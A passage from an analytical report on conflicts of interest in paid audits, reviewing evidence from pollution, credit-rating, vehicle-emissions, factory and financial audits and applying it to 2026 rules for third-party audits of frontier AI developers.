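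Results from neighbouring markets also vary. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds signs that DBRS, a newer agency, rated governments' debt relatively leniently to gain business, although pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to do so. In the insurance market, by contrast, ratings became more informative when S&P started to compete with A.M. Best, previously the only agency. Becker and Milbourn cite the study of that market as an exception to their own finding. Some AI risks have only one or two specialist evaluators, so the insurance case may be the closer match. A second evaluator could improve on a monopoly even if adding a fifth or sixth would lead evaluators to compete by being lenient.

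Competition also seems to improve the forecasts of equity analysts, who advise people on which shares to buy. Becker and Milbourn point out two differences from credit ratings. The institutions that use the advice pay for it, indirectly, and an analyst's mistakes show up quickly, whereas a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after its first rating. This suggests that competition does most harm when the audited company pays and errors take a long time to appear. Audits of AI companies for rare, catastrophic risks have both features.

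### Vehicle emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers choose the garage and pay a fee that the state sets, so a garage can't charge extra for leniency. A garage can still profit from being lenient, because drivers may return to it for repairs and servicing.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less than the one before. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had few regular customers, than at established ones. It had less effect on garages whose customers were less likely to leave.

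Bennett and colleagues checked whether cars might simply have been cleaner in places with many garages by comparing two kinds of test. For cars built before 1996, the garage measures the exhaust, and a dishonest mechanic can make a temporary adjustment or test a different car. For newer cars, a computer reads the car's own diagnostic system, which is harder to fool. Competition increased leniency more for the older cars, and cheating would explain that difference better than cleaner cars alone.

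As with Fitch, the customer paid throughout, so the study can't show what would happen if the state paid. It does show that customers can reward leniency in other ways when the fee is regulated. AI companies could do this with repeat contracts and access. The results for new garages are also worrying for AI, because laws that require audits would attract new firms with no reputation to protect and no loyal clients.

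A garage that passes a dirty car breaks a clear rule, and the driver usually knows it, so the study is mostly about deliberate cheating. Moore and colleagues believe such cheating is much rarer among auditors than unconscious bias, which makes the comparison with AI evaluators less direct.

### Factory audits

The most direct comparison between audits paid for by different parties comes from factories that supply international brands. The buyer of a factory's goods may pay for an audit of working conditions or require the factory to pay. In a 2016 study of nearly 17,000 such audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid than when the buyer did. Auditors also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before, which fits the worry that embedded evaluators will become friendly with a company's staff. Stein and colleagues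 cite the study as evidence that independence affects how well audits work.

Nobody assigned the payers at random, however. Buyers may have been more willing to pay for audits of suppliers they already distrusted, and those audits would have found more violations even if payment had no influence. Some factories may also have improved between audits. And nobody repeated the audits to establish how many violations each factory really had, as the back-checks did in Gujarat, so the gap could mean either that auditors working for factories missed violations or that auditors working for buyers were too eager to find them.

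Even so, this arrangement is the closest to a proposal to have an insurer or a large customer pay for an audit of an AI developer. The buyer has a reason to want accurate findings, since a scandal at a supplier can damage its brand. But it also wants cheap goods delivered on time. Similarly, a hospital or bank that has already built its systems around one company's AI model may not welcome bad news about that model.

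### How far the evidence carries over to AI

The industries differ from AI in ways that could make the effect of payment larger or smaller.

| | Clients | Standard | How mistakes come to light | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Hundreds of plants | Numerical limits | Rarely, without back-checks | Mostly neighbours |
| Corporate bond ratings | Many companies | Agencies' own scales | Defaults, often years later | Investors who rely on the ratings |
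| Emissions tests in New York | Millions of cars | Set tests with a pass or fail | Covert inspections | Mostly the public |
| Factory audits | Thousands of factories | Codes of conduct | Accidents, press reports, later audits | Mostly workers |
| Audits of frontier AI | A handful of developers | Few agreed standards | Incidents, leaks, later tests | Users and strangers |

Auditors in Gujarat misreported on a large scale, even though each could lose one plant and still have many others to work for. A specialist AI evaluator that lost one developer might lose a large share of its work, so the pressure to misreport could be stronger. But there are few AI evaluators, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations. They add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without a regulator.

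The lack of agreed standards probably makes AI audits more vulnerable to influence from whoever pays. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a plant had to invent a number, and another team could show it was false by measuring the same chimney ten days later. Where an AI evaluator's verdict rests on judgment, a second team could disagree with it but couldn't prove it was biased. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed in other fields had specific standards defining what the auditor should check.

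This problem affects some parts of an AI audit much more than others. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 40 of 200 dangerous questions, a second team can check the count by putting the same questions to the same model, much as the engineering colleges checked pollution readings. The Gujarat results are a reasonable guide to this kind of work, but a poor guide to an overall verdict that a model is unlikely to escape human control. That verdict resembles the ambiguous accounting problems in Moore and colleagues' experiment, where the payer had a smaller effect on approval rates.

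Pollution and vehicle tests are more relevant to catastrophic AI risks than bond ratings are, because the harm from a false pass falls on strangers. Investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so they have a reason to check it, but a driver whose car pollutes too much loses nothing from a false pass. Stein and colleagues studied nine American audit systems and found that public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. Advanced AI has all four features. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio equipment, private auditors do the testing and the government mainly supervises them. The study describes how governments have divided the work, but it did not measure whether audits with more public involvement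 were more accurate.

All of these industries also relied mainly on paid auditors, so none of the studies tested evaluators that charge nothing, such as METR and Transluce. In Gujarat, the plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors at the same time, and S&P gained a paying client when it changed its fees. The evidence is therefore more relevant to consultancies and future commercial verifiers than to a donor-funded evaluator that a company can decline to invite back.

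## Evidence on whether lenient auditors earn higher fees

Researchers disagree about whether companies pay lenient financial auditors higher fees. Evidence that leniency is rewarded is clearer in credit ratings, where issuers of complex securities gave more business to the agencies that rated them more favourably. Researchers have far more data on both industries than on AI. Since 2000, a commercial database has recorded what thousands of American listed companies pay their auditors, so researchers can look for suspiciously high fees.

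### How researchers estimate a normal fee

A high fee is suspicious only if the audit should have cost less. Simunic (1980), in *The Pricing of Audit Services*, gave researchers a way to estimate what an audit should cost. In a competitive market, the fee covers the auditor's work and the money it expects to lose through mistakes:

fee = cq + pL

Here q is the number of hours worked, c is the cost of an hour (including a normal profit), p is the chance that the auditor will have to compensate investors, and L is how much it would then pay. An auditor that works 2,000 hours at $150 an hour, with a 1 per cent chance of losing an $8 million lawsuit, would charge $300,000 + $80,000 = $380,000.

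Outsiders rarely know q or p, so researchers predict the fee from things they can see. A simplified version of the usual regression is

ln(fee) = β₀ + β₁ ln(assets) + β₂ complexity + β₃ risk + β₄ large firm + ε

A study might measure complexity by the number of businesses the client runs, and risk by whether the client made a loss. The "large firm" variable is 1 if the auditor is one of the four largest accounting firms (the Big Four) and 0 if not. The residual, ε, is the abnormal fee, the part of the fee that the other variables don't explain.

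Suppose that researchers measure fees in thousands of dollars and assets in millions, and estimate that

ln(fee) = 2.3 + 0.5 ln(assets) + 0.05 × businesses + 0.2 × loss + 0.25 × large firm

A company with assets of $400 million runs four businesses, made a loss last year and uses a Big Four auditor. Its predicted log fee is 2.3 + 2.996 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 5.946, which corresponds to a fee of about $382,000. If it paid $500,000, its log fee is 6.215 and its abnormal fee is 6.215 − 5.946 = 0.269, which means it paid 31 per cent, or $118,000, more than predicted.

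The predicted fee already includes a 28 per cent premium for using a large firm, so the abnormal fee excludes any premium that all the large firms earn for prestige or leniency.

Choi, Kim and Zang (2010), in *Do Abnormally High Audit Fees Impair Audit Quality?*, predicted audit fees from 21 characteristics of the company and its auditor, along with the industry and the year. Their model explained 81 per cent of the variation in log fees, but a quarter of companies paid at least 37 per cent more than predicted, and another quarter paid at least 27 per cent less. The company in the example would therefore not stand out. The accounting researchers William Kinney and Robert Libby estimated that Enron's audit fee in 2000 was two and a half times the normal level, which would have stood out.

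### Extra work or a reward?

The extra $118,000 might have paid for nearly 800 more hours of work because the company's records were disorganised, or compensated the auditor for a greater risk of being sued. Or the auditor might have done only the usual work and received the money as a reward for approving doubtful figures. The residual is the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

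| What researchers can check | If the extra fee covers work or risk | If the extra fee rewards leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable items in the accounts | Possibly more, because such clients are harder to audit | More, because the auditor allows them |
| Hours worked | Usually more than normal | About normal |
| Later corrections to the accounts | Fewer, if the extra work found the errors | More |
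| The fee after a change of auditor | Stays high | Falls, as rivals bid for the profit |

Most studies have relied on questionable items, the check that distinguishes least between the two explanations. They usually measure questionable items by a company's accruals, the gap between its reported profit and the cash it took in. A sale the customer hasn't yet paid for is an accrual. Researchers estimate the accruals that a company's sales and assets would normally produce, and call the rest discretionary. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

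### Studies that link high fees to lenient audits

Choi and colleagues analysed 9,815 sets of yearly accounts from 2000 to 2003. Among companies that paid more than the model predicted, those that exceeded the predicted fee by more had larger discretionary accruals. Their main estimate implies that paying double the predicted fee would go with discretionary accruals larger by about 1.9 per cent of a company's assets; the average was about 12 per cent of assets. Among companies that paid less than predicted, they found no significant relation. They argue that earlier studies missed the effect because they combined the two groups.

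Companies that paid their auditors well above normal for two years running had discretionary accruals of 13.6 per cent of assets, compared with 11.1 per cent for those whose fees moved closer to normal in the second year. The proposed explanation is that an auditor with an unusually profitable client has more to lose by objecting to its accounts.

However, complicated companies may have large accruals and also take longer to audit. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and had no data on audit hours, but they argue that complexity wouldn't explain why fees and accruals are related only when fees are above normal. They also found that clients with high abnormal fees made larger adjustments that raised profit and larger ones that lowered it, which fits poorly with the idea that the fees reward leniency. Managers sometimes hold back profit for a worse year, but a company that pays for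 leniency would more often want to report higher profit now.

An Australian study, *Abnormal audit fees and audit quality*, found that the further fees rose above normal, the less often auditors gave financially distressed companies a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. This opinion is the auditor's own verdict, whereas accruals are mainly the client's work. The result is harder to explain by extra work, since an auditor who charged more because a company was in trouble should, if anything, have warned more often.

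In South Korea, *The conditional effects of abnormal audit fees on audit quality* found that abnormally high fees were associated with worse accounts mainly at companies with poor share returns, no analysts following them or little influence from large investors. Fewer people would notice a lenient audit at these companies. Their records may also be messier, so the pattern supports the idea that companies reward lenient auditors with higher fees but does not prove it.

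Another Korean study, *The association between abnormal audit fees and audit quality after IFRS adoption*, examined a switch to international accounting standards that gave some companies more room for judgment. It concluded that auditors charged those companies more in return for letting them use it. But checking a judgment takes more work than checking a rule, so the auditors may have charged more because they had more to do. High fees for AI audits could also reflect either leniency or extra work.

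### Studies that link high fees to extra work

*Abnormal Audit Fees and Restatements* (Blankley, Hurtt and MacGregor, 2012) found that, in data from 2004 to 2007, companies with higher abnormal fees were less likely to have to correct their published accounts later, after allowing for the quality of each company's internal controls. This suggests that auditors who charged little had done too little work or underestimated the risk. A correction is better evidence of a bad audit than large accruals are, because the company has admitted the error. But a correction happens only if somebody finds the error, and a lenient auditor who keeps the client may never look for it. Earlier studies had found that companies with higher fees were more likely to correct their accounts.

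Two more studies have the same main title as the Australian one and reach different conclusions. Eshleman and Guo (2014) studied American companies that had both a reason and the means to manipulate their accruals to meet analysts' profit forecasts. Those that paid higher abnormal fees were less likely to have done so, which suggests more careful audits.

Choi and colleagues had no data on audit hours, but Behrend, Khan and colleagues (2020) did in *Abnormal Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, because South Korea publishes hours as well as fees. After controlling for hours, they found no significant relation between abnormally high fees and audit quality. Abnormally low fees were still associated with worse audits, regardless of how many hours the auditor worked, and they suggest that pressure on fees discourages good work. Similarly, the market fee in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest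 audit.

Another test is whether a company's abnormal fee persists when it changes auditor. If the company pays extra because it is difficult to audit, its next auditor will have to charge extra too, but if the extra is pure profit, rival firms should offer a discount to win the client. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2015) summarises a paper by Rajib Doogar, Paddy Sivadasan and Ira Solomon, who used American data from 2001 to 2012. Companies that moved from one Big Four firm to another kept about as much of their abnormal fee as companies that stayed, and most of it persisted even after a move to a smaller firm. The researchers concluded that abnormal fees consist mostly of costs that researchers can't see and are a poor measure of excess profit.

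This is strong evidence that the typical abnormal fee isn't a reward, though it doesn't rule out rewards in a minority of cases. The conclusion also depends on the large firms competing hard for one another's clients. A company that wanted leniency might have to pay its new auditor for it too, and the abnormal fee would then remain after the switch.

Moon helps reconcile the two sets of studies. Auditors that charge high prices across all their clients provide better assurance on average, as the theory of the prestige premium predicts. But when an auditor charges one client more than its usual rates would suggest, the extra money doesn't seem to improve the audit. A fee is therefore more suspicious when it is high for that auditor than when it is high for the market.

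### Consulting fees

A company that wants to reward its auditor can also buy consulting from it. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002) found that American companies which spent a larger share of their auditor fees on non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals, and more often just met or narrowly beat profit forecasts. They also found that companies which paid higher fees for the audit itself had smaller discretionary accruals.

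Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) found no significant relation between the consulting fees that distressed companies paid and their auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions. They also found no relation with abnormal fees for auditing, consulting or both together.

Both studies could be right, because an auditor might tolerate flattering profits but refuse to hide a likely bankruptcy, over which investors would sue. But later work mostly did not confirm the effect on profits. Choi and colleagues cite several studies that found no significant link between consulting fees and the quality of accounts, and they also found none when they replaced abnormal audit fees with abnormal consulting fees or abnormal total fees. That may be partly because consulting jobs vary so much. Their model explained only 66 per cent of the variation in consulting fees, so its estimates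 of the abnormal part are less reliable.

Companies may also reward lenient auditors with later contracts. *Future Non-audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* examined companies that bought little consulting from their auditor one year and more the next. Before the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, the companies with the most room to buy more had worse audits when they went on to do so. The effect was especially strong where managers had strong reasons to manipulate profits. A study that compared each year's audit with the same year's fees would have missed this. The study doesn't show that anyone promised the later contracts, but an auditor who merely hoped for them would have had the same reason to be lenient. A growing company might also need both more consulting and more aggressive accounting, which could also explain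 the result.

### What the largest firms charge

In Choi and colleagues' model, Big Four firms charged more than smaller ones for clients that looked similar. That difference may not reflect the value of a famous name, because companies that choose a large firm may differ in ways not included in the model. Two British studies tried to correct for that choice and got opposite results. Jane Ireland and Clive Lennox (2002) found that the correction more than doubled the large firms' premium among listed companies. Paul Chaney, Debra Jeter and Lakshmanan Shivakumar (2004) found that it eliminated the average premium among private companies, which have fewer outside investors to impress.

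If the largest audit firms earn a premium for strictness, their audits should also be better. *Can Big 4 versus Non-Big 4 Differences in Audit-Quality Proxies Be Attributed to Client Characteristics?* (Alastair Lawrence, Miguel Minutti-Meza and Ping Zhang, 2011) matched clients of large firms with similar clients of smaller ones. The matched groups did not differ significantly in discretionary accruals, the return investors demanded or the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Large firms' audits may therefore look better mostly because their clients are larger and better run.

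The study tested audit quality, not fees, so it doesn't show that the Big Four's fee premium disappears after matching. Matching also excludes the many large companies that no small audit firm could handle, and the Big Four may do better work for those companies. But if the Big Four charge more without auditing better, companies are paying for a name that investors trust more than they should. In AI, a well-known evaluator could similarly charge more without being stricter.

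### Low first-year fees and opinion shopping

In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, DeAngelo (1981) explained how competition alone can produce low-balling, the first-year discount described earlier. Suppose an audit costs $10 million a year, plus $3 million in the first year while the auditor learns the client's business. Because changing auditors is a nuisance, an established auditor can charge $11 million before the client will leave, making $1 million of profit in each year after the first. If auditors expect to keep the client for five such years, competition will push the first-year fee down to $8 million, a loss of $5 million. Ignoring interest, the winner breaks even over the six years, with $63 million in both fees and costs.

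Fees would look abnormally low in the first year and abnormally high afterwards, though the auditor makes only a normal profit overall. DeAngelo argued that the discount doesn't make the auditor lenient, because the auditor has already given up that money, whatever it reports. The client's influence over the auditor comes from the later profits, so banning the discount wouldn't remove that influence.

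Discounts on first-year audit fees may be smaller than they look. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, found that the usual tests are biased. When a company changes auditors, the old and new auditors usually both do some of that year's preliminary work, so the new auditor's fee alone understates the cost of the audit.

Companies can also change auditors in the hope of a better opinion, which researchers call opinion shopping. Early studies compared opinions before and after a change and found little improvement, but this method can miss the benefit of switching. For example, a struggling company might have a 60 per cent chance of a bad opinion from its old auditor and a 40 per cent chance from a new one. Switching would cut its risk by a third, but if it still got a bad opinion, the comparison would show no improvement.

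Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated what audit opinions British listed companies would have received if they had made the opposite choice about changing auditors. The estimate was that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often. By this estimate, companies left auditors likely to be strict and stayed with those likely to be lenient. Lenient auditors were therefore rewarded by keeping the client, even if their fees did not rise. The result depends on how accurately the statistical model predicts the opinions companies would have received.

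### More business for generous rating agencies

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, measured this kind of reward directly. They studied securities that banks create by pooling loans, such as mortgages, and selling the pool in slices (tranches) with different levels of risk. The issuers paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch to rate these securities. An agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, so it would lose the fee if the issuer chose another agency instead.

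For each deal and agency, Efing and Hau added up the value of all the securities that the agency rated for the issuer from six months before the deal to six months after. They converted the deal's ratings into the extra interest that investors usually demand on securities with those ratings. The main sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs from 1999 to 2011.

Large issuers might get better ratings because they make better securities. To allow for this, Efing and Hau compared how different agencies treated the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76 per cent more business than it gave Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two agencies equal amounts. They also accounted for overdue loans, guarantees and other signs of risk.

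Rating agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. A one-standard-deviation increase in business, which is roughly fourfold, went with a 41 per cent fall in the extra interest that the ratings implied. That figure treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, and the exact fall is about a third. On an average deal of $2.1 billion, the difference would save the issuer roughly $700,000 to $800,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value.

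Moody's withheld its top rating from 33 per cent of the average deal, but from only 26 per cent of the average deal by the largest tenth of its clients. Those clients' loans were not safer. Where Efing and Hau had data on the underlying loans, 1.4 per cent of those clients' loans were at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the deal, compared with 1.2 per cent across all the deals Moody's rated.

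S&P and Moody's later settled with the American government over inflated ratings of such securities. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), rating agencies have blamed the inaccurate ratings on the securities' complexity. Complexity alone would not explain why agencies rated their best customers' securities more favourably. Efing and Hau found that this favouritism was greater for deals with many tranches, where outsiders would have had more trouble spotting it. It was also greater in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when few loans defaulted and an agency was less likely to be caught.

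The study can't show whether an agency favoured an issuer to keep its business or the issuer moved its business to an agency that was already generous. The difference matters a great deal for the question of who pays whom, but much less for whether leniency earns more, because the more generous agency has more business either way. An issuer might also have picked the agency whose methods suited its kind of loan, in which case the agency profited from being lenient without distorting its judgments, as Birch did in the earlier example.

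Efing and Hau counted the value of the securities, not the fees. Big clients may get discounts, so an agency's income probably rose by less than its business did. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* describes research showing that complex securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted much more often than other bonds with the same ratings. The housing crash hit those securities especially hard, so honest mistakes could explain part of the difference in default rates.

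### What fees could reveal about AI auditors

Even if companies published every fee, researchers could not estimate a normal fee for a frontier AI audit the way they do for financial audits, because Choi and colleagues' model has more variables than there are frontier developers. If one developer's audit were unusually expensive, the reason might be that the company is uniquely complicated, and researchers would have no similar companies to compare it with.

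Because there are so few clients, publishing what each audit cost the auditor in hours, staff and computing would be more practical than running a regression. Anyone could then work out the auditor's profit. A large profit would be a reason to re-examine the audit, but it wouldn't prove leniency, because the auditor might be charging more for its prestige.

A normal profit would be only weak evidence that an auditor isn't lenient, because competition can push lenient auditors' fees down to their costs, as in the earlier worked example. A low fee might be a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat and in Behrend and colleagues' Korean data, but an efficient auditor with good software could also charge low fees.

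The results of Lennox and of Efing and Hau suggest that researchers should pay more attention to what happens after an audit. If developers regularly invited back evaluators who gave them favourable reports and dropped those who did not, that would be evidence that they reward favourable reports, even if every audit cost the same. Researchers would still need an independent check on the findings, because a developer with safe models would get favourable reports from an honest evaluator too, and might have good reasons to keep the same evaluator.

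## Rules for auditors whom the company still chooses and pays

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026 that let AI companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Lawmakers have tried to limit how companies can use that power to reward leniency. Most of their rules come from financial auditing, where American companies still pay their own auditors, but under terms that Congress changed after Enron collapsed.

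The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the company's chief executive or head of finance, the firm can't audit that company for a year. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee, because managers may have something to hide. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms' work and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies.

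### The rules in December 2026

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. From 2028, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The penalty for failing to do so is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. If a strict audit cost $10 million, as in the earlier worked example, a developer could save money by paying the penalty instead, though the bad publicity might cost it more than it saved.

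The Illinois auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The report must name the people who did the audit and explain how they handled conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. But the developer can redact the report before publishing it, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so officials who suspected an auditor of leniency would have to start from the redacted one.

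California passed two laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but legislators later passed a version without the lawsuit protection that had worried him. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" and allows a court to take an audit into account without treating it as proof. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in the rules for their own auditors.

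The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must be on it, and the public can report auditors for misconduct. Most outside evaluations today are voluntary safety tests that don't check compliance with state law, so evaluators wouldn't have to register to do them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two levels of auditing. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. This audit is easier to pass if the developer promises little, although officials would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers that have spent at least $10 billion over the same period, and have revenue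 above $5 billion, would also have to hire a government-licensed IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide an unfavourable one from the government.

The House referred the bill to committee in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, says the bill would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. It could therefore replace the Illinois audit rather than add to it.

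| Rule | Status | Who must have an audit | Main limits on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Law; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | No contingent fee; no other financial interest in the developer |
| California's SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | Nobody | No contingent fee; freedom from the developer's control |
| California's AB 1405 | Law; registration from 2029 | Nobody | No auditing its own work; no job talks during the audit |
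| Connecticut's pilot | Law | Developers that want the certificate | State approval, for up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Large frontier developers, yearly; the largest also at least every six months | No contingent fee; no financial interest; a licence to assess the largest |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Companies that signed | None defined |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | The largest online platforms and search engines, yearly | No contingent fee; limits on related consulting; ten years at most |
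| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Independence from the developer |

Virginia may add to this list. Its legislators have asked a state commission how to license IVOs, and Transparency Coalition expects them to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

The rules are loosest in voluntary commitments. Desai points out that the White House Accord, which AI companies signed in September 2026, doesn't define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues note that the EU code requires an independent evaluation only if the company can find a qualified evaluator. This gives companies that don't want an evaluation a reason not to search hard for an evaluator.

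### Contingent fees and rotation

A ban on contingent fees stops a developer from offering $5 million for a pass and $2 million for a fail. An inspector can usually check compliance by reading the auditor's contract. But the developer can still wait to see the result before deciding whether to renew the contract.

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million in profit on each audit and expects a 90 per cent chance of being rehired after a favourable report, but 40 per cent after an unfavourable one. A favourable report then adds $500,000 to its expected profit from the next audit alone, even though neither audit's fee depends on the findings.

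The developer could remove this reward by hiring the auditor for a single term, with no option to renew it or end it early. Rotation rules only partly remove the reward. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner to change, which brings in someone with fewer personal ties to the company, but the audit firm still wants to keep the client. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to change firms, but only after ten years, so a firm can still have up to nine renewals to win.

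Shorter terms would cost more, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. In the earlier example of low-balling, an audit cost $10 million a year plus $3 million in the first year. Changing auditors every ten years would bring the average to $10.3 million a year, and changing every three years would bring it to $11 million. The extra cost might be worth it. A bigger obstacle in AI is that some risks have only one or two credible evaluators, so a company would end up rehiring the same ones.

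Rotation also leaves the company free to pick another lenient auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors there from passing most violations. Rotation would do more if the next auditor had a reason to expose the last one's mistakes, but an auditor that hopes for more work from the company may prefer not to expose them.

### Consulting contracts and job offers

A company that can't pay extra for a favourable audit can still reward the auditor by buying other services from it. The Digital Services Act deals with this better than most of the AI laws. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. The promise matters because the reward may come after the audit, as the American evidence on later consulting contracts suggests. But the rule doesn't cover unrelated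 consulting, which could be worth just as much to the auditor.

AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing anything they designed, built or ran for the company. This covers Desai's example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then judges whether they work. The law also bans, more broadly, business relationships that would "reasonably be expected to impair" the auditor's independence. That might cover a consultancy that sells the developer's AI to its own customers, as Accenture does with Claude, but officials would have to decide. Licensed accounting firms are exempt from these rules if they follow their profession's standards.

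The FRONTIER Act would stop a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so although owning shares would clearly count, a large consulting contract might not.

AB 1405 also restricts individual auditors. They may not look for or discuss a job with a company while auditing it, and former employees must usually wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for there. Earlier drafts would also have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but the final law lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

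Even a 12-month wait would only delay the reward, and an evaluator who expected to double their salary by joining an AI company would probably still think the job worth waiting for. A much longer wait might work better, but evaluators are already scarce, and some might not have become evaluators if it had meant giving up a career at an AI company.

Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. If a long wait would leave too few experts, they suggest letting recent employees of an AI company do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. They also say a lead auditor should hold no shares directly in the audited company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. Many experts own shares in AI companies. Former employees of a private company may not be able to sell theirs quickly, and anyone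 with an index fund may own a small part of several AI developers.

### Caps on income from one client

A cap on the share of income that an auditor can earn from one client limits how much the auditor would lose by offending that client. Such a cap would be hard to meet in AI. Suppose an auditor's only income is $2 million a year from each of five frontier developers, so that each supplies 20 per cent of the total. To meet a 10 per cent cap while keeping those fees, the auditor would have to earn another $10 million a year from other sources, doubling its income to $20 million.

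In general, an auditor with n equally large frontier clients and a cap of c must earn at least 1 − nc of its income elsewhere:

| Frontier clients | With a 10% cap | With a 15% cap | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Even five equal clients is optimistic, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they differ in size. A new auditor with one client would exceed any cap. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit than the 10 or 15 per cent used in other professions. They add that auditors could meet a lower limit more easily if they also worked for smaller AI companies or did other kinds of work. California's two laws set no cap.

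A cap would also favour large consultancies, which have more sources of income. Accenture would pass easily despite selling Claude, and METR would pass despite relying on AI companies for tokens and access. A cap would be a good measure of dependence only if it counted tokens and joint sales as well as fees.

Regulators could instead apply the cap to each team or office. That might have exposed how much Arthur Andersen's partners on the Enron audit depended on Enron, but a team that specialises in frontier AI would almost certainly exceed the cap.

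### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Disclosure rules suit a field with few experts because they let people with conflicts of interest keep working. They also assume that readers know how to use the information. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped other people guess the value of a jar of coins, and some earned more if the guesses were high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher advice, and the guessers did not discount it enough. A reader who learns that an AI auditor once worked for the company must also decide how much to discount the findings, which is harder because there is no known answer to check them against.

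The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, relies heavily on disclosure. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and fill in a checklist for each evaluation. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment must not depend on the results.

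Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has large gaps. Its checklist omits job talks, past consulting and whether evaluation staff recently worked for the developer. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous four years. He gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI before helping to write Transluce's report on how models including GPT-4o behave in conversations about mental health.

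The standard bans developers from controlling their evaluators but doesn't ban developers' competitors from doing so, although evaluators must disclose any shares that a competitor owns in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded evaluator the following year. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, and a rule aimed only at leniency wouldn't address that. Bak-Coleman also criticises how the standard treats evaluators' relatives and friends, and donors who have a stake in AI companies.

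These criticisms are his response to people involved in the Forum, who had referred him to AEF-1 after his first essay. They apply more to the checklist than to the whole standard, which also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. METR did disclose the job talks that its checklist missed. But a general duty depends on evaluators recognising their own conflicts, and research on unconscious bias suggests that people are bad at this. The Forum could easily fix part of the problem by adding a question about the past four years.

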